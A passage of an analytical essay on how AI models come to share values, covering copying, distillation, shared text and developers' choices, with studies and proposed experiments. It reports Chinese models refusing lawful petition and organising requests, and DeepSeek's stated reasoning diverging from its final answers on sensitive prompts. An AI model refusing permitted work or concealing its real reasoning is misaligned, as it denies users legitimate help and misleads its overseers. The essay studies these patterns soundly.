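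Copying isn't needed to explain most of these favourites. When Parikh gave four base models a short list of common answers in each category, they already ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. Fine-tuning then made the models give these answers far more often. "Serendipity" may be an exception. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the model's most common answer. In the examples that taught the model to use software tools, an imitation random-word generator produced "serendipity" more often than any other word.

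Rare answers are better evidence of descent. Of the 93 models that had a relative in the study, 56 had a relative as their closest match on uncommon answers. The expected number would have been 43 if models had chosen at random among answers of similar rarity. But when Parikh examined each of the 5,460 pairs separately and allowed for how often each model gave unusual answers, no pair stood out. A 96-question test can therefore detect that families exist, but not that one particular model descends from another.

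### Shared errors

Models' wrong answers to factual questions seem comparable to scribes' copying mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options.

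But a third is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70 per cent of people who miss a question choose one option and 15 per cent choose each of the other two, two of them picked at random will agree 53.5 per cent of the time. A matched baseline would come from people who missed the same questions.

Kim and colleagues also used regression to find which pairs of models shared the most errors. In this set, agreement was 2.2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation of additional accuracy in either model. In a second set of 349 open models, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture added 7.6. Accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers, perhaps partly because they get the easy questions right and their remaining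 errors are on questions with especially tempting wrong answers.

Extreme agreement is harder to dismiss. When Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time. By comparison, two closely related Llama models agreed 97 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the Google and Writer models, but agreement this close is a good reason to look for one.

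Models can also make similar forecasting errors without copying each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. But two forecasters who had never met would make the same error if they had read the same news and an unlikely event then happened. Rival models that train on much of the same text would often be in this position.

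### From shared text to shared values

Even if we are certain that a student matches a teacher, the match shows only that the student learnt from the teacher's text. We would still have to show that the student also picked up a value. Rawat and colleagues identified a teacher using only thirty-two mathematics answers, whereas Tang and Yen started with thousands of questions in their experiments on caution. A developer could therefore leave clear traces of a teacher in a model without noticeably changing the model's politics or refusals.

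We could look for a value in the same way that Rawat and colleagues look for a teacher, by comparing a model with its earlier version. Suppose we put the same political questions to the earlier version, the later version and the suspected teacher, and write their answers as lists of numbers $v_R$, $v_S$ and $v_T$. The share of the distance to the teacher that the student has covered is

$$m = \frac{(v_S - v_R)\cdot(v_T - v_R)}{\lVert v_T - v_R\rVert^2}.$$

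If $m$ is 0, the student hasn't moved towards the teacher, and if it is 1, the student has covered the whole distance. We would also need to calculate $m$ with the teacher replaced by models that the student did not learn from. If QwQ-32B had moved 40 per cent of the way from its preview version towards DeepSeek-R1, and 35 per cent of the way towards several unrelated models, most of the change would look like a general trend.

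For many models at once, we could use a regression on pairs of models:

$$V_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_{ij} + \beta_2 T_{ij} + \beta_3 C_{ij} + \beta_4 M_{ij} + u_i + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is how similar the values of models $i$ and $j$ are, and $D_{ij}$ is how closely they appear to be related by descent. $T_{ij}$ is the gap between their release dates, $C_{ij}$ describes their capabilities, and $M_{ij}$ is how far their markets overlap. The terms $u_i$ and $u_j$ allow for models that resemble every other model more or less than usual, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. If $\beta_1$ is positive, more closely related models have more similar values than we would expect from their release dates, capabilities and markets.

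A measure of descent that ignores models' capability or release date could give the wrong answer. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that highly capable models from different families had similar values, while successive releases within one family differed. If capable models also tend to have more teachers in common, descent would appear to explain a similarity that came from capability.

The measure of descent should come from text that has nothing to do with values, such as mathematics or code. Otherwise the same political answers could make two models look both related and alike in their values. The regression should also include how much pretraining text two models share, where developers disclose it, since PhyloLM can make models look related when they were only trained on similar web text. Noise in the estimate of descent would usually make $\beta_1$ look smaller than it is.

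Pairs of models are also not independent. Sixty models form 1,770 pairs, but each model appears in 59 of them, so one odd model can affect many results. Linguists have ways to deal with this. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) compared pairs drawn from 81 languages by geographical distance and by relatedness, with a separate term for each language, like $u_i$ above. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) used a Mantel test, in which researchers shuffle the languages' labels thousands of times and count how often a correlation as strong as the real one appears.

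No published study appears to have run this regression on models' values. The analysis by Kim and colleagues has the right form, but it explains shared errors rather than shared values and uses company and architecture in place of estimated descent.

In a study of values, having the same developer is a poor proxy for shared descent, because two models from one developer also share staff, rules and customers. Pairs of American and Chinese models would be more useful, since most of the alleged distillation involves Chinese models trained on the outputs of American ones. Some of those pairs would be close in descent but sold in different markets, which would help separate the effect of copying from the effect of customers.

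## Cases in which one cause changes and the others stay fixed

Sometimes two developers differ in one likely cause of a value but share most of the others. Economists call such a comparison a natural experiment. Natural experiments with AI models are imperfect because companies that differ in one way usually differ in several, but they can rule out some explanations that a correlation across many models can't.

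### Grok, a developer with a different aim

xAI probably trains Grok on much the same web text as its rivals use, and it sells to many of the same people. Its aim is different. *PoliticsBench* describes Grok as tuned for assertive, "anti-woke" answers. If shared text or copying settled a model's politics, Grok should lean left like the rest, and if the developer's choices settled them, it should not.

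The benchmark tested eight models in 20 role-plays on subjects such as a union drive or a carbon tax. Each role-play had four stages, and each stage pressed the model harder to take a side. Three judge models scored the responses on five liberal and five conservative traits, which combine into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models leaned clearly left.

The paper gives three different overall scores for Grok: −22.7, −17.84 and −7.81. Only the last comes with a standard deviation, 30.83. Over 20 scenarios that implies a standard error of $30.83/\sqrt{20} \approx 6.9$, so the score is about 1.1 standard errors from zero, which fits the reported p-value of 0.27. The discrepancy matters less than it seems to, because two of the scores come from tables that list every model, and in both tables Grok is 32 points to the right of the nearest other model.

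However, the judges gave a deliberately balanced answer a score of 15.5, which makes 15.5 a better centre for this scale than zero. Using −7.81 as Grok's score, Grok was 23 points to the right of that centre, and the other seven models were 9 to 23 points to the left. Grok was about as far from balance as Meta's Llama.

Part of Grok's distance from the others is manner. The scoring counts "moral certainty" as a conservative trait and "nuanced pragmatism" as a liberal one, so a model that argues firmly for anything moves to the right. Those two traits supply 14.5 of the 45.4 points between Grok and Claude. On the five topics for which the paper summarises each model's position, Grok was never alone. Claude also opposed a $25 minimum wage, for example, and DeepSeek also opposed a carbon tax. (Grok was one of the three judges as well, although the judges agreed closely.)

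In other studies, Grok is closer to the rest of the models. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, tested Grok 1.5 in late 2024 and found it ideologically similar to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Google's and Meta's models differed from these, describing people known for progressive causes more favourably. On the Swiss questionnaire that Barmettler used, Grok 4.20 fell in the same cluster as every other model. It voted no on nearly all his referenda, but it rejected progressive proposals (91 per cent) almost as often as conservative ones (94 per cent), which looks more like a tendency to reject change than a right-wing position. In the Washington Post's test, Grok leaned left.

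xAI may have changed course between versions, but that can't be the whole explanation, since *PoliticsBench* tested Grok 4.1 and the later Grok 4.20 sat with the others. The kind of test seems to matter a good deal.

Rozado moved models to chosen places on the political spectrum by fine-tuning them on modest amounts of slanted text, so a developer can change a model's politics fairly easily. Where Grok's politics differ from other models', xAI's own choices are therefore the most likely cause. The left lean that Grok still shows on questionnaires is more likely to be inherited from its training data, because xAI has no obvious reason to want it. We can't tell from Grok whether that lean came from human writing or from other chatbots, since xAI could have trained on both.

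### Chinese and Western models

More causes differ between American and Chinese models, including the law, most of the customers and probably the raters. Developers in both countries still collect much of the same web text, and if the distillation accusations are right, some Chinese models were also trained on the outputs of American ones.

Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was. The researchers labelled each person by the causes that person supports or opposes, such as environmentalism or free markets. Compared with American models answering in English, Chinese models answering in Chinese gave lower ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean,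 Russian and Chinese leaders.

That comparison changes both the language and the developer, and Buyl and colleagues show that language alone shifts the ratings. Their regional profiles also subtract the average rating for each political cause, which removes whatever the regions have in common. Suppose there were only two regions, and models from one rated environmentalists 0.80 out of 1 while models from the other rated them 0.76. The profiles would show +0.02 and −0.02, but not that both ratings were high. Models can therefore reflect their creators' ideology in this sense and still share most of their values with one another.

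Baidu and Alibaba are both Chinese companies, so comparing their models holds the law fixed. Baidu's model was relatively favourable to people associated with central planning, and to China and Russia over the United States and Europe. Alibaba's Qwen was on the opposite side of the Chinese group. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one. If so, customers would be a separate cause of a model's values. However, the study did not set out to identify causes, and two companies are too few to establish one.

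Later work has challenged the idea that a model's country of origin determines its values. Barmettler placed Chinese and Western models in the same political space and found no effect of origin on their questionnaire answers (p = 0.87). Because he asked the questions in German, he takes the models' agreement as evidence against pretraining text as the cause. But Chinese and Western companies can download the same German web pages, so shared text could also explain the agreement.

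The most direct reply is from Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that thousands of Chinese and American people also answered. One covers six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, and the other has respondents rate how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce and euthanasia. Chinese law requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so if law and local customers determine a model's morals, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people.

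On both surveys, all the models that answered, including the Chinese ones, resembled Americans more than Chinese people. On the 19 actions, the average gap in similarity was 0.30 in favour of Americans. Calculated from the regression, the gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, so it was only slightly smaller for models with a Chinese developer. On the moral concerns, the developer's country made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

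Haslett and colleagues also checked this against a human baseline. On the moral concerns, the average Chinese participant's answers resembled those of individual Americans slightly more than those of individual Chinese people, so some resemblance to Americans on that survey needs no explanation involving AI. The tilt toward Americans was still substantially stronger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average.

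Companies that sell abroad may want answers that foreigners like, which could help explain the result. But Baidu's Ernie 4.5 shows the same tilt on the moral concerns, and Buyl and colleagues describe Baidu as the company looking to the local market. The distillation campaigns that the US government describes can't be the whole reason either, because they began in late 2024 and Baichuan 2, one of the ten Chinese models, dates from 2023. Its developers could have used ChatGPT's outputs by then, so an earlier and smaller amount of copying remains possible.

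### Topics that the Chinese state controls

Models from China answer differently from other models on subjects that matter to the Chinese government. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

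Pan and Xu picked out 30 political topics that people in China can discuss fairly openly. Refusal rates for Chinese and other models differed much less on these topics than on sensitive ones. This counts against the explanation that Chinese models are just weaker or more cautious, because they would then refuse far more often on harmless topics too. The language of the question mattered less than who made the model, which counts against training text as the only cause.

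Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing a single cause in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or drafting a statement about a policy. They wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of requests that the models refused in English.

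| Developers | Request about China | Request about a foreign democracy | Request about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for petitions in Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The model, its training text and its teachers were the same in both cases, so general caution can't explain the difference.

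American models also refused more often when the request was about China, even though they had no Chinese law to obey. They may treat organising a petition there as dangerous for the user. Subtracting their 22.9-point gap from the Chinese models' 62.1-point gap leaves about 39 points for causes specific to Chinese developers. This figure is rough because the American models' refusals of requests about foreign democracies could not fall below zero.

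The refusals also follow the priorities of Chinese censors, who tolerate some criticism but suppress attempts to organise people. Chinese models refused 33 per cent of requests to express an opinion and 60 per cent of requests to mobilise others. Refusals rose just as much when the activity supported the government, from 24 to 54 per cent, but by only 8 points for non-political community events. When requests were written in Chinese, the effect of naming China fell to about 20 points, partly because the models more often gave evasive answers than outright refusals.

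Other evidence suggests that developers added these restrictions to what the models had already learnt. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's final answers differed most from its written reasoning when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or included mobilising language. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found internal features in Qwen3-8B that correspond to Chinese government narratives and have no counterpart in the model it was compared with. Strengthening one of these features made Qwen produce such a narrative when asked only "What's on your mind?" This shows that the political content is in the model's weights, but not when in training it got there.

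Some restrictions are applied outside a model's weights. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving harmless claims and with requests involving 50 factual claims critical of China. The two rates differed by less than 10 points for ten of the models. The paper attributes part of the low compliance of two Chinese labs' models to censorship, some of it by the service that delivers the model rather than by the model.

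The models thus agree on divorce, euthanasia and Swiss policy, but disagree on Xinjiang or a petition in Shanghai. This pattern would arise if models inherit their values and developers overwrite them only where the pressure is strong. Chinese regulators audit answers on politically sensitive subjects, but nobody audits answers about divorce. Because changing a model's values takes work, the developer leaves in place whatever the model picked up about divorce from its training text or from a teacher model.

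Separate selection by Chinese customers poorly explains the moral values, because Chinese people answer those surveys differently from the models. But the pattern could come from either copying or a common source. A Chinese model trained without any American model's outputs could learn the same moral values from English-language web pages, and its developer could then overwrite the same political answers.

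An overwritten value can pass to other models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues' finding that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carries over to models distilled from it. A company that distils R1 for its reasoning could therefore import the priorities of Chinese censors, even if no customer asked for them. The finding also contradicts any general rule that refusals don't survive distillation.

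### When the rules change

A new law changes the legal pressure on a developer but leaves most of its training text the same. China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu tested one Chinese model based on a version from before that date, ChatGLM, and it refused only 10 per cent of the questions asked in Chinese. The three later Chinese models refused 32 to 60 per cent. Models from outside China hardly changed over the same period. Legal pressure would produce this pattern, but the comparison includes only one Chinese model from before the rules, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused fewer questions.

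In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which *ConsistencyAI* (2025) describes as setting principles to prevent ideological bias in AI models. The order gave American developers who want federal customers a new reason to make their models more neutral. If such pressure determines a model's politics, these companies' models should have moved towards the centre together.

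No published study appears to have measured the same developers' models before and after the order for this purpose. Barmettler's data come closest, since he questioned models between January 2025 and March 2026. He compared 12 pairs of older and newer versions, and six moved in each direction. A significant result would have required at least ten pairs to move the same way, which would happen only 39 per cent of the time even if every pair had a 75 per cent chance of moving towards the centre. He also didn't choose the pairs so that one version came from before the order and the other from after it.

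Developers' different scores on Anthropic's test of even treatment show that they have not all converged, but scores from a single point in time can't show which developers changed.

A proper test would compare developers who want federal contracts with developers who don't:

$$D = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}),$$

where $A$ is the average left lean of models from American companies that sell to the government and $F$ is the average for foreign companies that do not. If $A$ fell from 30 to 18 while $F$ fell from 28 to 25, $D$ would be −9. Subtracting the foreign change removes any general trend, such as newer web text.

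Timing would also help detect copying. French and Chinese developers are under no pressure from the order, so if their models became more neutral some months after the American ones, the most likely reason would be that they had trained on newer American outputs. Researchers would need to measure $D$ soon after the change and again later, because copying would gradually shrink it. They would also need access to the older models, which companies often withdraw.

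### The same ratings on different base models

In a designed experiment, researchers can choose the training data, which stays hidden in natural experiments. Christian and colleagues ran the closest existing test of how the starting model's influence compares with the reward's. They trained reward models from different companies' models on the same human preferences. This training made the Llama and Gemma versions more similar, but differences remained.

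They also traced the difference to its source. For each possible one-word answer, they compared the probability $p$ that one model gives it with the probability $q$ that the other does:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p).$$

If Gemma answers "Freedom" 10 per cent of the time and Llama 50 per cent, the score is $0.3 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.48$. A word that both models almost never use scores close to zero, however large the ratio between its two probabilities. To check the score, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the score identified those words better than the alternatives they tried.

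When researchers asked the models for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma, the same split as between the reward models built on them. The gap generally grew with model size, so this pair of values is an exception to the finding that more capable models agree more.

The experiment is an incomplete test of copying against convergence because it did not train a student on a teacher's outputs or measure political values. The reward models also started from finished assistants, so the initial difference could come partly from Meta's and Google's own post-training. However, the pretrained versions differed in the same way, so at least some of the difference came from pretraining.

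If the same is true of politics, similar ratings alone probably didn't make rival models as close as they are. The models would have needed similar starting points, which could have come from human text or copying. Christian and colleagues got much the same result from two separate collections of ratings, so it probably doesn't depend on one unusual group of raters. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards words about relationships even more strongly than those built on Gemma.

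### Models trained only on older text

Pythia is the best available case of a model that never saw ChatGPT's writing. Ceron and colleagues found that it mostly leaned the same way as models trained on newer text, but less clearly. On international cooperation and spending cuts, it was between support and opposition.

Pythia's weaker lean could mean that chatbot text has since strengthened the lean of newer models, or just that many of Pythia's answers were unusable. Researchers could separate these possibilities by training several models of the same size on the same amount of text. They would train one only on pages from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and the others on those pages with 5 or 20 per cent replaced by chatbot writing on the same subjects. They would then train all the models to act as assistants, using examples that people wrote. If the first model leaned left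 as much as the others, human writing would be enough to explain the lean. If the lean grew with the share of chatbot text, copying through the web would be at least part of the cause.

Adding chatbot text to old pages is better than comparing old pages with new ones. Human opinion has also changed since 2022, so a comparison by date would mix that change with the spread of chatbot text.

### A crossed experiment

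Tang and Yen varied the teacher, and Christian and colleagues varied the starting model while keeping the ratings fixed. Neither experiment shows how the causes combine, and their effects probably don't simply add up. For example, hidden traces pass best between models with the same base, and the same reward changes a model by different amounts depending on where it starts. A decisive experiment would train every base model with every combination of teacher and reward.

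| Cause | First setting | Second setting | Third setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer A's | Developer B's | One trained only on text from before ChatGPT |
| Teacher | None (examples written by people) | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
| Reward | None | Real users' ratings of ordinary answers | Reward for political balance |

This gives 27 combinations. Training three models per combination, each with a different random seed, makes 81 models in total. Small models would be enough, since researchers have already found inherited values in models with a few billion weights.

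Both teachers should start from developer A's base model. Students built on A could then pick up hidden traces that students built on the other two bases probably could not. The teachers would answer the same mathematics and programming questions, and the researchers would remove any answer that touched on politics. They would also train about 20 arbitrary habits into each teacher, such as an unusual phrase or an odd way of numbering steps. They should assign these habits to the teachers at random, so that no habit has a natural connection with the left or the right.

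The researchers would measure every model three times: at the start, after it had learnt from the examples and after the reward. They should use a questionnaire, concrete policy votes and role-plays, because Grok and the Swiss referenda show that one kind of test can give a misleading picture. They should also record refusals and count the teacher's habits. The political lean $V$ of a finished model would then be

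$$V = \mu + B + T + R + (B \times T) + (B \times R) + (T \times R) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average lean of all the models, and $B$, $T$ and $R$ are the effects of the base, teacher and reward. The products represent how one cause changes the effect of another, and $\varepsilon$ covers chance and anything that depends on all three together. Each explanation predicts a different result.

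| Explanation | Political lean | Arbitrary habits |
|---|---|---|
| Copying through visible text | Follows the teacher on all three bases | Follow the teacher on all three bases |
| Copying through hidden traces | Follows the teacher mainly in students built on A | Visible habits can still pass to students on every base |
| Common source | All three bases lean the same way with no teacher and no reward | None of the teachers' habits appear |
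| Convergent selection | Models with the same reward end up alike, whatever their base or teacher | Still differ by teacher |
| By-product of ratings | Shifts under ratings of ordinary answers, though nobody rated politics | Still differ by teacher |

More than one row could be true, and the experiment would show how much each contributes. Suppose students of the left-leaning and right-leaning teachers are 20 points apart before any reward. If the reward for balance reduces the gap to 4 points, it has removed 80 per cent of the inherited difference, and the finished models will look as if they had converged even though they started by copying. If users' ordinary ratings leave a gap of 18 points, they do little to remove a copied value, which can survive as a hitchhiker.

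We can estimate in advance how small an effect the experiment could find. If models trained in the same way differ by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two teachers, with 27 models each, has a standard error of

$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{27}} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}.$$

Testing whether two bases respond differently to the teachers means comparing four groups of nine models, which raises the standard error to $3\sqrt{4/9} = 2$ points. A 2-point gap between teachers would stand out from chance, but that gap would have to differ between bases by about 4 points for the difference to stand out.

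Such an experiment shows what each cause can do at the chosen strength, but not how strong that cause was at any company. Developers could bring the experiment closer to their real training by using their own ratings and realistic amounts of another model's text. If students that kept more of a teacher's habits also kept more of its politics, then finding a rival's odd habits in a commercial model would be evidence that some of that model's politics came from the rival too.
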